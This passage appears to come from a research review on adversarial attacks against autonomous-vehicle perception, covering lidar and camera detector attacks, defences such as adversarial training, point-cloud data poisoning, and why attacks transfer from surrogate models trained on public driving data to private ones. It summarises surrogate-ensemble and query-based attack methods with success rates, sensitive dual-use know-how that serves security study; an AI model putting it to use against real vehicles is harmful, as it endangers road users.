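Differences between reported results can still come from how each study defines success. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) counts only vehicles that disappear, and only if the detector had found them before the attack with a confidence above 0.5 and an IoU above 0.7. Tu and colleagues also count false detections. *SABER* reports results at IoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which makes them easier to compare with those of other studies.

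A more serious problem is that researchers often use the same dataset to train the detector, design the attack and test it. *SABER* optimised its objects on 28,130 frames from the nuScenes training set, which is also the set normally used to train detectors, and tested them on 6,019 frames from the validation set. The attacker then has the recordings the detector learned from, and the test frames come from the same cameras and cities. Carmakers train their models on other recordings, which outsiders do not have.

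Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the model and its training data. By that definition, anyone who attacks a detector trained on public data has some white-box knowledge, even without the weights. *Agent-OBJ* uses only the detectors' boxes and confidence scores, so its attack is black-box in the usual sense. But it targets published research detectors and optimises a separate object for each frame, using repeated queries that might not be possible with a private model.

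The publishers of KITTI and nuScenes withhold their test-set labels. For this reason, *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, which simulates water mist and smoke, measured its attacks on 3,000 frames from the training and validation sets of each dataset. A detector may behave differently on frames it was trained on, so the success rates could be higher or lower than they would be on an unfamiliar road.

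Public recordings also let researchers study attacks without the hardware. Khan and colleagues simulated a combined attack on camera and lidar by pasting pedestrians into KITTI images and adding matching points to the lidar data. They list factors the simulation omits, including weather, overexposed sensors, the infrared filters in car cameras and the timing of laser pulses, and they do not claim that the attack would work on the road.

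### Defences

Shen and colleagues found six times as many attacks as defences, while in drone security the numbers were almost equal. Companies may have unpublished defences, so the published record probably understates how much protection exists.

Six of the nine defences in the survey look for inconsistencies. A solid car blocks laser pulses, for example, so lidar points from behind a supposed car suggest that the car is not there. Other defences compare the objects that different sensors detect. One of these could not process data as fast as the camera and lidar delivered it. Only three of the eight defence papers included tests against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

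Defenders also need data. Five of the eight papers required an additional dataset, and checking camera data against lidar data requires synchronised recordings from both sensors.

Tu and colleagues tried to make the detector itself more robust through adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns:

θ* = argmin over θ: E[max over x̃: L(F(x̃; θ), y)]

Here F is the detector, x̃ is an altered scene, and θ, y and L are again the weights, the correct labels and the loss. The inner step searches for the alteration that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Tu and colleagues kept one roof object and updated it five times for each update of the detector, because designing a new object at every step would have taken too much computing.

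Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 49.76% to 14.97%. Feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth out unusual image features, brought it down to 10.82%. Average precision on unaltered scenes, a standard measure of a detector's accuracy, fell only from 84.64% to 83.97%. JPEG compression, a simpler defence that removes fine detail from images, lowered the attack's success rate only to 49.60%. Tu and colleagues suspect that an object optimised for many poses does not depend on fine detail.

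The combined defence was much better at preventing missed vehicles than false detections. The share of vehicles that the object hid fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the share of attacks that produced a false detection fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Training against the object does not correct the misalignment between camera and lidar data that probably causes many of the distant false detections. Tu and colleagues also warn that the defence may not work against kinds of attack that were not included in the detector's training.

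These figures come from XENITH, not KITTI. They show that driving data can support a strong defence, but they don't show that public data would have been enough. Most universities, unlike companies with their own fleets, need public releases to do this work.

### Newer benchmarks and test platforms

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for using outdated attacks and detectors. It tests recent lidar detectors on nuScenes and Waymo data with four white-box attacks and one black-box attack, and looks for design choices that make a detector vulnerable.

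The criticism applies to some recent work. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacks two camera-based detectors on nuScenes with three established methods, including the one-step gradient attack from 2014. All three alter pixels directly, so the results provide little evidence about physical attacks.

Other researchers are trying to test the whole vehicle. Shen and colleagues built a simulation platform called PASS so that different groups could run attacks and defences in the same driving scenarios. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for simulated driving, to evaluate attacks on complete driving agents.

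*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects CARLA to physical vehicles. The platform includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks, works with Apollo and openpilot, and supports several commercial cars. It can also record a driver's brain activity and eye movements, and how often the driver takes over. The paper gives no results on how robust any system is.

Khan and colleagues point out that CARLA and similar simulators were built for developing driving software, not for studying attacks. To simulate a laser attack properly, a simulator would have to model the weather, the camera's response to different wavelengths and the point at which the sensor saturates.

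### Poisoning public driving data

Researchers have paid much less attention to poisoned training data, which is the subject of only three of the 48 papers in the survey by Khan and colleagues. One is about a backdoor, a hidden response that a model learns from poisoned examples. In that paper, traffic cones trigger errors in lane detection. The other two papers are about lidar.

Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, studied the effect of adding synthetic examples to a poisoned dataset. Developers often add such examples when they have too little data, a practice known as data augmentation. Earlier studies, mostly on images, had suggested that augmentation weakens the effect of poisoning.

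Although Lazrag and colleagues were interested in vehicles, they ran their poisoning experiments on ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed 3D objects, rather than on driving recordings. They trained a classifier to tell two classes apart, using 1,500 training objects and 300 test objects per class. To poison an object in the targeted class, they deleted half of its points at random and left its label unchanged. They raised the poisoned share in steps from 0% to 40% and repeated each experiment five times.

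In one version, the classifier learned from the original objects. In the other, a generative network learned from the partly poisoned objects and produced synthetic ones, which replaced the originals for the targeted class. Both versions used training sets of the same size. The attack success rate was the increase in the number of missed objects of the targeted class, divided by the total number of objects in the test.

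| Poisoned share | Success without augmentation | Success with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

Augmentation made the poisoning about three to five times as effective. The rates understate the effect on the targeted class, because half of the test objects belonged to the other class. At 40% poisoning, the additional misses were about 12% of the targeted class without augmentation and 35% with it.

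Lazrag and colleagues then estimated the consequences for a vehicle. They drew a graph of how sensors, training data and driving functions depend on one another, modelled on the nuScenes recording car, and entered the success rates as probabilities. At 40% poisoning, the estimated impact on the vehicle's decision-making was 4% without augmentation and 13% with it. They set some of the links using their own judgement and used no vehicle or driving simulator, so these percentages are not crash risks or measured rates of bad decisions.

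The experiment gives developers a reason to check data before they augment it, but it reveals little about the datasets that companies and universities have released. Recognising a single, complete object is much easier than finding a car in a sparse lidar sweep. An attacker would also have to get the altered objects into the data, which is easier with a collection that accepts contributions from strangers than with KITTI or nuScenes, whose publishers made the recordings themselves.

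Lazrag and colleagues say that few suitable point-cloud datasets exist for extending the test to vehicles. But KITTI and nuScenes both include 3D boxes that could be used to cut out individual cars and pedestrians, so a version of the experiment with real lidar data seems feasible.

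## Why an attack designed on one model can work on another

A surrogate model trained on public driving data helps an attacker only if attacks on it transfer to the private model. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share that transfers can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Computer scientists have several explanations for transfer and have tested them mostly on image classifiers.

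### Transfer between halves of a dataset

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they searched for the smallest change that would make it misread each test digit, then gave the altered digits to the other two networks.

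Networks trained on the other half misread 5% to 8% of these digits, compared with 2% to 3% when the researchers added random noise of about the same strength. The rates were low partly because the changes were only just large enough to fool the network they were designed for. When the researchers made the changes about 40% larger, the rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while the error rate with random noise stayed under 3%.

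The two networks trained on the same half misread 96% and 98% of each other's enlarged examples, despite their different sizes. Sharing the exact training images therefore made a big difference, at least for these three small networks. An attacker with public driving data is in a worse position than either comparison suggests, because both halves of MNIST came from the same source, whereas a carmaker's private recordings probably come from different cameras and roads than KITTI's.

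### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a simple formula for how much of an attack survives the move to another model. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss. For a small change δ to the input x, the target's loss L_t is approximately:

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + δ · g_t

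The attacker doesn't know g_t, so they take a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient instead:

δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. Substituting this step into the first formula gives:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

Here ε is the length of the whole step, not the limit on each pixel as in the one-step attack described earlier. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the target, so the cosine is 1. For any other surrogate, the cosine is the attack's effect as a fraction of the white-box effect.

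Suppose an image has 10,000 values between 0 and 1, and the target gives the correct label a probability of 90%. The target's gradient has a length of 5, and the attacker takes a step of length 2, which changes a typical value by 0.02. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 with any given gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, the results are:

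| Direction of the step | Cosine | Change in loss | New probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient | 1 | +10 | 0.004% |
| Surrogate's gradient | 0.1 | +1 | 33% |
| Random | about ±0.01 | about ±0.1 | 81% or 99% |

A perturbation that follows a surrogate's gradient still has ten times the effect of one in a typical random direction, even when that gradient is 84 degrees from the target's, which is almost a right angle. This may be enough to make another label more probable than the correct one. The linear approximation is rough, so the white-box figure is not exact, but the comparison shows why a poor copy of a private model can be useful to an attacker.

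The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which the carmaker can influence. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a penalty on complexity during training, shortened the gradients and made a model of a given type harder to attack. They also considered how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data, a third factor that the formula leaves out. If the loss changes a lot, an attack may exploit a quirk of one sample and fail on the target. Simpler, more regularised surrogates had more stable losses, and attacks on them transferred better on average.

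Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 8 and 9, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 others. The better the gradients aligned, the closer the transferred attack came to causing as many errors as a white-box attack. With the simpler surrogates, attacks worked about as well when the researchers used only a fifth of the surrogate's training data. They conclude that an attacker needs almost no knowledge of most classifiers, only a small amount of similar data. But their surrogate data were as similar as possible to the target's, since both sets came from MNIST.

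### Alignment in larger networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed both adversarial examples and their transfer between models to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that this explanation did not fit larger networks. They measured the gradients of five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average cosine between the gradients of any two models was 0.01 to 0.04, which they describe as almost orthogonal.

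That may understate the alignment, because the measured average cosines are roughly 4 to 16 times what two random directions would typically give. Networks of this kind usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026.

Even so, the attacks transferred better than such small cosines suggest. Liu and colleagues altered 100 photographs using 100 optimisation steps on a single model, and each of the other models misclassified 61% to 95% of them. The changes were large, averaging about 23 of the 255 brightness levels, but random noise of that size caused errors in only about 14% to 33% of images. With changes of between one and two levels, at most 16% of the attacks transferred.

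An attack can transfer between models even when their gradients at the original image have little in common. A likely reason is that the gradient describes a model only near that image, while a long series of steps leads far away from it. Liu and colleagues varied one photograph along two directions and mapped how each of five models labelled the results. The region with the correct label had similar boundaries in all five, so a change that left the region in one model often left it in another.

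Physical attacks change part of the image a great deal, so the cosine at the unaltered scene may be a poor guide to whether they transfer to another model.

### Shared fragile patterns

Neither similar gradients nor similar boundaries explain why separately trained models resemble each other. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the cause is in the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

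E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature can be predictive but fragile. An example might be a faint texture that is common in photographs of trucks but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model uses fragile features as readily as robust ones.

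To show that fragile features are predictive, the researchers made a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, and labeled it with that class. A picture that was obviously a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

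The new network classified 63% of the test pictures correctly when the researchers had chosen the false labels at random, and 44% when they had given all the pictures in each class the same false label. Ordinary training gives 95%, and guessing would give 10%. The objects people recognise in the training pictures could hardly have helped the network, and in the second version they pointed to the wrong answer. The network must have learned mainly from the faint changes, so these contained patterns that also occur in real pictures.

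The researchers then trained five network designs on a dataset of this kind made with one network, ResNet-50. Attacks on ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that learned more from this dataset. Five designs is a small sample, but the result supports the idea that attacks transfer when models have learned the same fragile patterns. If so, an attacker can find a private model's weaknesses without copying its weights, as long as the attacker's own data contain the patterns that model relies on.

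Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not use such features and do not transfer. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to another explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### When roads, cameras or lidars differ

If attacks transfer because models learn the same patterns, a difference in training data should matter less for objects that look alike in both datasets. Cars and pedestrians look much alike in Karlsruhe and Pittsburgh, so models trained in either city could learn many of the same patterns. But speed-limit signs are round in Germany and rectangular in the United States, so an attack that relies on the round border would be of little use against a model trained only on American signs.

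Other patterns come from the camera. Lenses, sensor noise, sharpening and image compression leave faint traces, and a model may learn traces that another camera doesn't produce. An attack that alters an image file can exploit these traces. A printed object has to rely on coarser patterns that are still visible after printing and at a distance. Different cameras are more likely to record those patterns in the same way, so physical attacks may lose less of their effect than digital ones when the cameras differ, although they are harder to carry out.

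Lidars probably differ more. The number of beams and the scanning pattern determine where points land on a car, so a detector may learn a point spacing, or a strength of laser returns, that is peculiar to one device. As this explanation predicts, Tu and colleagues' roof object worked much less well on the dataset it was not designed for. But the two datasets differed in location as well as sensors, so we can't tell from this result which mismatch mattered most.

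Two models may also share patterns learned in an earlier stage of training. Developers often start with a network already trained on general photographs, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further for their own task. If a carmaker and an attacker start from the same public network, their models could share weaknesses even if their driving data have little in common.

### Why chosen errors transfer less

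An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. When Liu and colleagues designed targeted attacks on a single ImageNet model, that model gave the chosen label every time, but other models gave it in only 0% to 4% of cases. Making larger changes to the images hardly increased how often the other models gave the chosen label.

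The maps of the models' labels help explain this. The boundary around the correct label was similar in all five models, but beyond it the models often gave different labels. With two versions of a one-step untargeted attack, pairs of models that were both fooled gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 43% of cases. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region with the correct label, while a targeted one has to move it into a region whose position varies between models.

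Newer methods have improved targeted transfer, but it remains difficult. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to design attacks on a standard ResNet-50, then tested the attacks on three other classifiers. No pixel could change by more than 16 of 255 levels. The best method produced the attacker's chosen label in 11.7% of cases on average, and none of the others exceeded 2%. Untargeted attacks with the same limit succeeded in 6% to 72% of cases, depending on the method.

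Some driving errors fit these two categories only loosely. Making a detector report a car that isn't there is close to a targeted attack, because the model has to produce one specific output. Hiding a car is more like an untargeted attack, but it can be harder than fooling a classifier, because the attack has to suppress every candidate box that fits the car. These results suggest that hiding an object from a private model should usually be easier than making the model recognise a false object chosen by the attacker.

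### Using several surrogates

An attacker can also optimise one pattern against several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues did this for targeted attacks by solving:

minimise over x′: −log(Σ αᵢ · Pᵢ(y′ | x′)) + λ · d(x, x′)

- Pᵢ(y′ | x′) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen wrong label y′ for the altered image x′.
- αᵢ is the weight of surrogate i, and the weights add up to 1.
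- d measures the difference between the altered image and the original x, and λ sets how much that difference counts. In these experiments λ was 0, and the number and size of the optimisation steps limited the change.

The researchers used four of their five models as surrogates and the fifth as the target, and repeated the experiment with each model as the target. The target gave the attacker's chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, compared with at most 4% when the attack used a single surrogate. For untargeted attacks, at least 94% of the altered images fooled the target, even though the changes were smaller than in the tests with one surrogate.

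The alignment formula helps explain the gain. Suppose each of k surrogates has a gradient of the same length, with a cosine of c with the target's gradient and r with every other surrogate's. The cosine between their average gradient and the target's is then:

k · c / √(k + k(k − 1) · r)

If c and r are both 0.1, one surrogate gives 0.1, four give about 0.18, and a very large number give about 0.32. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each surrogate and keeps what they have in common. If the surrogates are nearly identical, r is close to 1 and adding more barely changes the result.

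This can't be the whole explanation, because using several surrogates improved targeted attacks when the optimisation took many steps but not when it took a single step.

Liu and colleagues also tested Clarifai's private image-recognition service without knowing its model's design or training data. They uploaded 100 targeted images designed on one surrogate model and 100 designed on four. The researchers judged that the service gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the first set and 76% of the second. It gave labels close to the target label for 2% of the first set and 18% of the second.

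The five ImageNet models had different designs but the same training data. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) reports that using several surrogates also helps when the target has learned from a different kind of picture, such as photographs of birds, cars or aircraft. Neither study tested this, but surrogates trained on different public driving datasets might be more useful than several trained on KITTI, because patterns that occur in all the datasets are more likely to occur in a carmaker's recordings too. If so, the variety of public datasets could matter more than the size of any one.

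### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training, which Tu and colleagues used to protect their detector, may also help attackers. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that models trained this way make better surrogates. They collected 36 network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and chose eight small models as surrogates and 16 larger ones as targets. They then used the surrogates to design untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of altered photographs that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

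| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Using an adversarially trained surrogate gives a large advantage when the target is also adversarially trained, but only about six percentage points when the target is a standard model. Adversarial training still protected targets against attacks designed on standard surrogates. The table also counts photographs that the targets would have misclassified without an attack. Most of the adversarially trained models classify only 57% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly, so the attacks caused fewer errors than the table shows.

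Awad and colleagues think adversarial training makes a model rely on patterns that more models share. When they mapped which pixels influenced the classification of an ostrich, the adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feathers and background. This fits the idea of fragile features, because a model that can no longer use many of them has to depend on the broader patterns that remain, which other models also use.

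Wang and colleagues offer similar evidence. They marked each pixel according to whether raising its value would increase the loss, reduce it or hardly affect it. The maps for robust classifiers matched each other more closely than the maps for standard ones did, even when the classifiers had different designs.

But they also warn that tests with large changes can exaggerate transfer. A change of 16 brightness levels, the limit that Awad and colleagues used, may damage an image enough to confuse many models even if they share no particular weakness. At that limit, a simple attack designed on a robust surrogate fooled standard classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for one designed on a standard surrogate. When Wang and colleagues reduced the limit to four levels, the same attack succeeded only 5.8% of the time between robust classifiers and 2.8% between standard ones.

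It is unclear which limit is more relevant to a car. A printed patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than 16 levels but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The result could matter if carmakers adopt adversarial training, because an attacker can use the same technique on a surrogate trained with public data.

### How similar the data must be

None of these theories establishes how similar two datasets must be for an attack to transfer. The alignment formula requires the cosine between the two models' gradients, which nobody can calculate from a description of the datasets' cameras and cities. An attacker can't measure it directly either, because that requires the private model's gradient.

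The most detailed evidence comes from another field, deepfake detection. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to tell real images of faces from manipulated ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then compared pairs of models that shared one of these properties with otherwise similar pairs that did not. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, and with an attack using Expectation over Transformation, which optimises each change to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. The table gives the increase in the attack success rate, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared a property. The rate is the share of manipulated images that the target had recognised before the attack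 and accepted as real afterwards.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Expectation over Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

How much similar data mattered depended heavily on the attack. Designers of physical attacks on cars often average over viewing conditions too, which suggests that shared data may matter a lot for them. But the two attacks differed in other ways, and both altered image files rather than real objects.

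Overlap between training sets also did not reliably predict whether attacks would transfer. One training set contained all four kinds of manipulation in the study. With Expectation over Transformation, attacks transferred between models trained on this set and models trained on a single kind in 24% to 34% of cases for three of the kinds. For face editing, the rate was only 13% to 14%. A surrogate trained on part of a carmaker's data might therefore work well or badly, depending on which part.

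However, attacks could still succeed when the surrogate and target had different training data. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images. For 64% of the images, at least one attack designed on a remaining surrogate fooled the target. That is an upper bound, because an attacker would have to know which surrogate to use for each image. Without these exclusions, the average success rate for a single surrogate was 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for the other attack.

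Researchers could run a similar experiment for driving. They could train the same detector separately on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo data, measure how well the resulting models' gradients align, and then change the camera, city or lidar one at a time in a simulator.

### From classifiers to driving systems

The alignment formula applies to any model whose loss has a gradient, including a detector. But someone attacking a car can change only an object's shape and colours, so the gradients that matter are those with respect to these properties, not every pixel. Two models' gradients could be poorly aligned over the whole image but well aligned with respect to the object's shape and colours, or the reverse.

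Detectors that combine camera and lidar data can also differ in how much they rely on each sensor. If the surrogate relies mainly on the camera and the target on lidar, an attack may fail even if both have learned the same patterns from images. Tu and colleagues found that the camera branch was the weaker one in their detector, but a private model may balance the two sensors differently.

Production systems generally track objects over many frames, while the classifiers in these experiments judged one image at a time. Suppose an attack transfers in 60% of frames. If success in each frame were independent of the others, the chance of fooling the target in ten frames in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attack instead worked in every frame on 60% of approaches to the object and in none on the rest, the chance would be 60%. Successive frames look alike, so the true figure is probably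 somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from a success rate for single images.

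## How well attacks transfer between datasets and models in the laboratory

A surrogate model trained on public driving data will usually differ from the carmaker's model in both training data and design. Laboratory studies can vary these separately. The results suggest that an attack loses most of its strength when the sensors and cities change, even if both models have the same design, and that it often fails almost completely between models with unrelated designs.

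### Eight kinds of mismatch

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) compares a surrogate with its target on the source of the training images, the network's architecture, and the class balance (the share of training images in each class). The surrogate can match or differ from the target on each of these, which gives eight cases.

The researchers trained classifiers for three easy tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, and kept 10,000 per set. They used three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) and four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. They trained 72 models in total, one for each combination of task, image source, architecture and class balance.

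Each model then served as a surrogate for attacks on all 24 models for the same task, including itself. Seven attack methods were used, for a total of 12,096 tests. Another 864 tests used simple changes that require no surrogate, such as blurring or adding a black square. Each test used 300 altered photographs, and the attack success rate was the share that the target model misclassified.

| Case | Training images | Architecture | Class balance | Attack success |
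|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | Higher |
| 2 | Same | Same | Different | Higher |
| 3 | Same | Different | Same | Much lower |
| 4 | Same | Different | Different | Much lower |
| 5 | Different | Same | Same | Higher |
| 6 | Different | Same | Different | Higher |
| 7 | Different | Different | Same | Much lower |
| 8 | Different | Different | Different | Much lower |

Architecture made the biggest difference. In cases 5 and 6, surrogates trained on other photographs still worked fairly well because they shared the target's architecture. Most attacks failed in cases 3 and 4, where the surrogate was trained on the same photographs as the target but had a different architecture. Simple changes, such as covering part of the picture with a black square, did better than the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and most often when the architectures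 differed. An attacker whose surrogate has a different architecture from the target might therefore do as well with a simple change.

Transfer also depended on the task. The classifiers that told bicycles from motorbikes made almost no mistakes on unaltered pictures, and attacks transferred poorly between them. Attacks transferred much better between the classifiers that told men from women, which were less accurate. The strongest method, which was designed specifically to transfer, fooled these classifiers nearly every time in four of the eight cases.

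When a target model had been trained on few examples of a class, it was easy to make it misclassify pictures of that class and very hard to make it misclassify pictures of the other class. Cars far outnumber bicycles in most road recordings, so if detectors behave the same way, it could be easier to make one label a bicycle as a car than a car as a bicycle. This is a guess based on two-class image classification, which is a much simpler task than detecting objects in traffic.

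The study offers little evidence on how the source of the data affects transfer, which is the question that matters most here. Its separate test of data source compares Bing surrogates attacking Google targets with Google surrogates attacking Bing targets. The surrogate and target data come from different sources in both cases, so the comparison can't show how much an attacker loses by not having the target's data. The statistical result is also puzzling, because Alecci and colleagues report a significant difference for cats and dogs, where their two curves almost coincide, although the visible difference is in the results for men and women.

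The two sets of photographs were also very similar, since both came from web searches for the same things and the researchers checked both by the same rules. That similarity may be part of the reason architecture mattered more than data in this experiment. KITTI and a carmaker's recordings differ more, in cameras, mounting height, streets and sometimes continent.

### From public recordings to a company's own

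Tu and colleagues came closer to testing whether attacks transfer between public and private data. They designed one object to sit on a vehicle's roof using KITTI and another using XENITH, Uber's own data, then tried each object on both datasets. They counted an attack as successful if it hid the vehicle or caused a false detection.

Any bulky object on a roof can confuse a detector, so some objects succeed by chance. The last column of the table therefore subtracts the success rate of objects with random shapes and colours, to show how much the design contributed.

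| Designed on | Tested on | Success rate | Random objects | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 34.68% | 7.64% | 27.04 |
| XENITH | KITTI | 18.22% | 7.64% | 10.58 |
| XENITH | XENITH | 49.76% | 9.17% | 40.59 |
| KITTI | XENITH | 16.88% | 9.17% | 7.71 |

Only the last two rows bear on data release. Someone with the company's data gained 40.59 points over a random object, and someone with only the public data gained 7.71, or 19% as much. In the other direction, the object made with company data kept 39% of the advantage of one made with KITTI. Subtracting the random object's result is a rough correction, because some vehicles may be so hard to detect that any object would hide them. But it gives a fairer picture than the raw rates, which suggest that the public data achieved a third of what the private data did.

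The two directions of transfer are more alike when only hidden vehicles are counted. The KITTI object hid 14.20% of vehicles on XENITH, compared with 5.06% for random objects and 43.15% for the object designed there. It therefore kept 24% of the designed object's advantage over random objects, and the corresponding figure for the XENITH object on KITTI is 26%. Most of the asymmetry comes from false detections. The KITTI object caused fewer false detections on XENITH than random objects did (2.86% against 4.15%), while the XENITH object caused more on KITTI than the object designed for KITTI (6.12% against 4.38%). Many false detections depend on small misalignments between camera and lidar, which may differ from one recording car to another, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

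Tu and colleagues describe the result more favourably, noting that the transferred objects did better than objects optimised against the lidar branch alone. But the lidar-only attack was weak, succeeding in at most 15% of cases. They suspect that differences in image resolution and hardware reduced transfer, and leave the question to future work. Differences between the cameras seem more likely to be the cause than differences between the lidars, since most of the attack's strength came from the image.

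Both detectors were versions of the same research model, MMF, so this experiment corresponds to the favourable cases 5 and 6 above. An outsider who also had to guess the architecture would probably do worse. But the researchers made no special effort to help the object transfer, such as optimising it against several detectors or varying the image resolution, either of which might have raised the 19%. The tests used only altered recordings and involved no production system.

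### When the target answers queries

Moving the roof object from KITTI to XENITH changed both the scenes in which the attacker optimised the object and the recordings used to train the detector. In *BadPart*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed only the scenes.

The researchers attacked networks that estimate a value for every pixel. Some of these networks estimate the distance to each point in a single photograph, and others estimate optical flow, the apparent movement of each point between two video frames. The researchers placed a square patch covering 2% of the image at its center and tried to make the patched area seem farther away or appear to move. All the target models were trained on KITTI. The researchers made one version of the patch using KITTI scenes and the other using nuScenes images.

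The table shows the average error in the patched area for Monodepth2, a distance model, and FlowNetC, an optical-flow model. A higher error means a stronger attack.

| Queries to the target | Distance error, nuScenes images | Distance error, KITTI images | Flow error, nuScenes images | Flow error, KITTI images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 28.6 m | 19.4 m | 149 pixels | 166 pixels |
| 100,000 | 42.5 m | 28.4 m | 209 pixels | 270 pixels |
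| 200,000 | 65.1 m | 45.2 m | 314 pixels | 492 pixels |
| 300,000 | 78.4 m | 66.2 m | 504 pixels | 696 pixels |

The patch made with a dataset the target had not trained on was stronger against the distance model at every stage than the patch made with the target's own training data. It was weaker against the flow model but still caused very large errors. The attacker therefore did not need the target's training images.

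BadPart's result is much better than the roof object's because BadPart uses no surrogate (first column). It makes small random changes to part of the patch, sends the altered images to the target, and measures how much each change increases the error. From these measurements it estimates the direction in which to adjust the patch. BadPart therefore optimizes the patch against the target itself and needs the dataset only for backgrounds.

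With up to a million queries, the black-box attack worked almost as well against Monodepth2 as a white-box attack with access to the model's weights, causing a distance error of 89.8 m compared with 91.0 m. It was far less successful against the flow model PWC-Net, where it caused an error of about 5 pixels, compared with 149 for the white-box attack. It also needed many queries against every model. In Monodepth2, the distance error was only 1.9 m after 1,000 queries and 2.4 m after 10,000.

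Few people outside a car company could send that many queries to a car's perception model and read its outputs, though Cheng and colleagues note that a hacker extracted distance estimates from a Tesla in 2021. Online services are easier to query. In less than four hours, the researchers sent 50,000 queries to a Google service that estimates depth in portraits, and they reduced the estimated distance of the patched area by 43.5%. They edited image files directly in all these tests, and they say that nobody has yet worked out how to run such an attack with physical patches.

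The roof object and the patch are hard to compare, because the two studies attacked different kinds of model and a patch that always sits in the middle of the picture is much easier to optimise than an object on a moving car. If the comparison holds, the scenes an attacker uses matter less than the model that guides the optimisation. Public recordings would then be more valuable for training a surrogate model than as a source of street scenes, which a dashcam could also provide.

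### End-to-end planners

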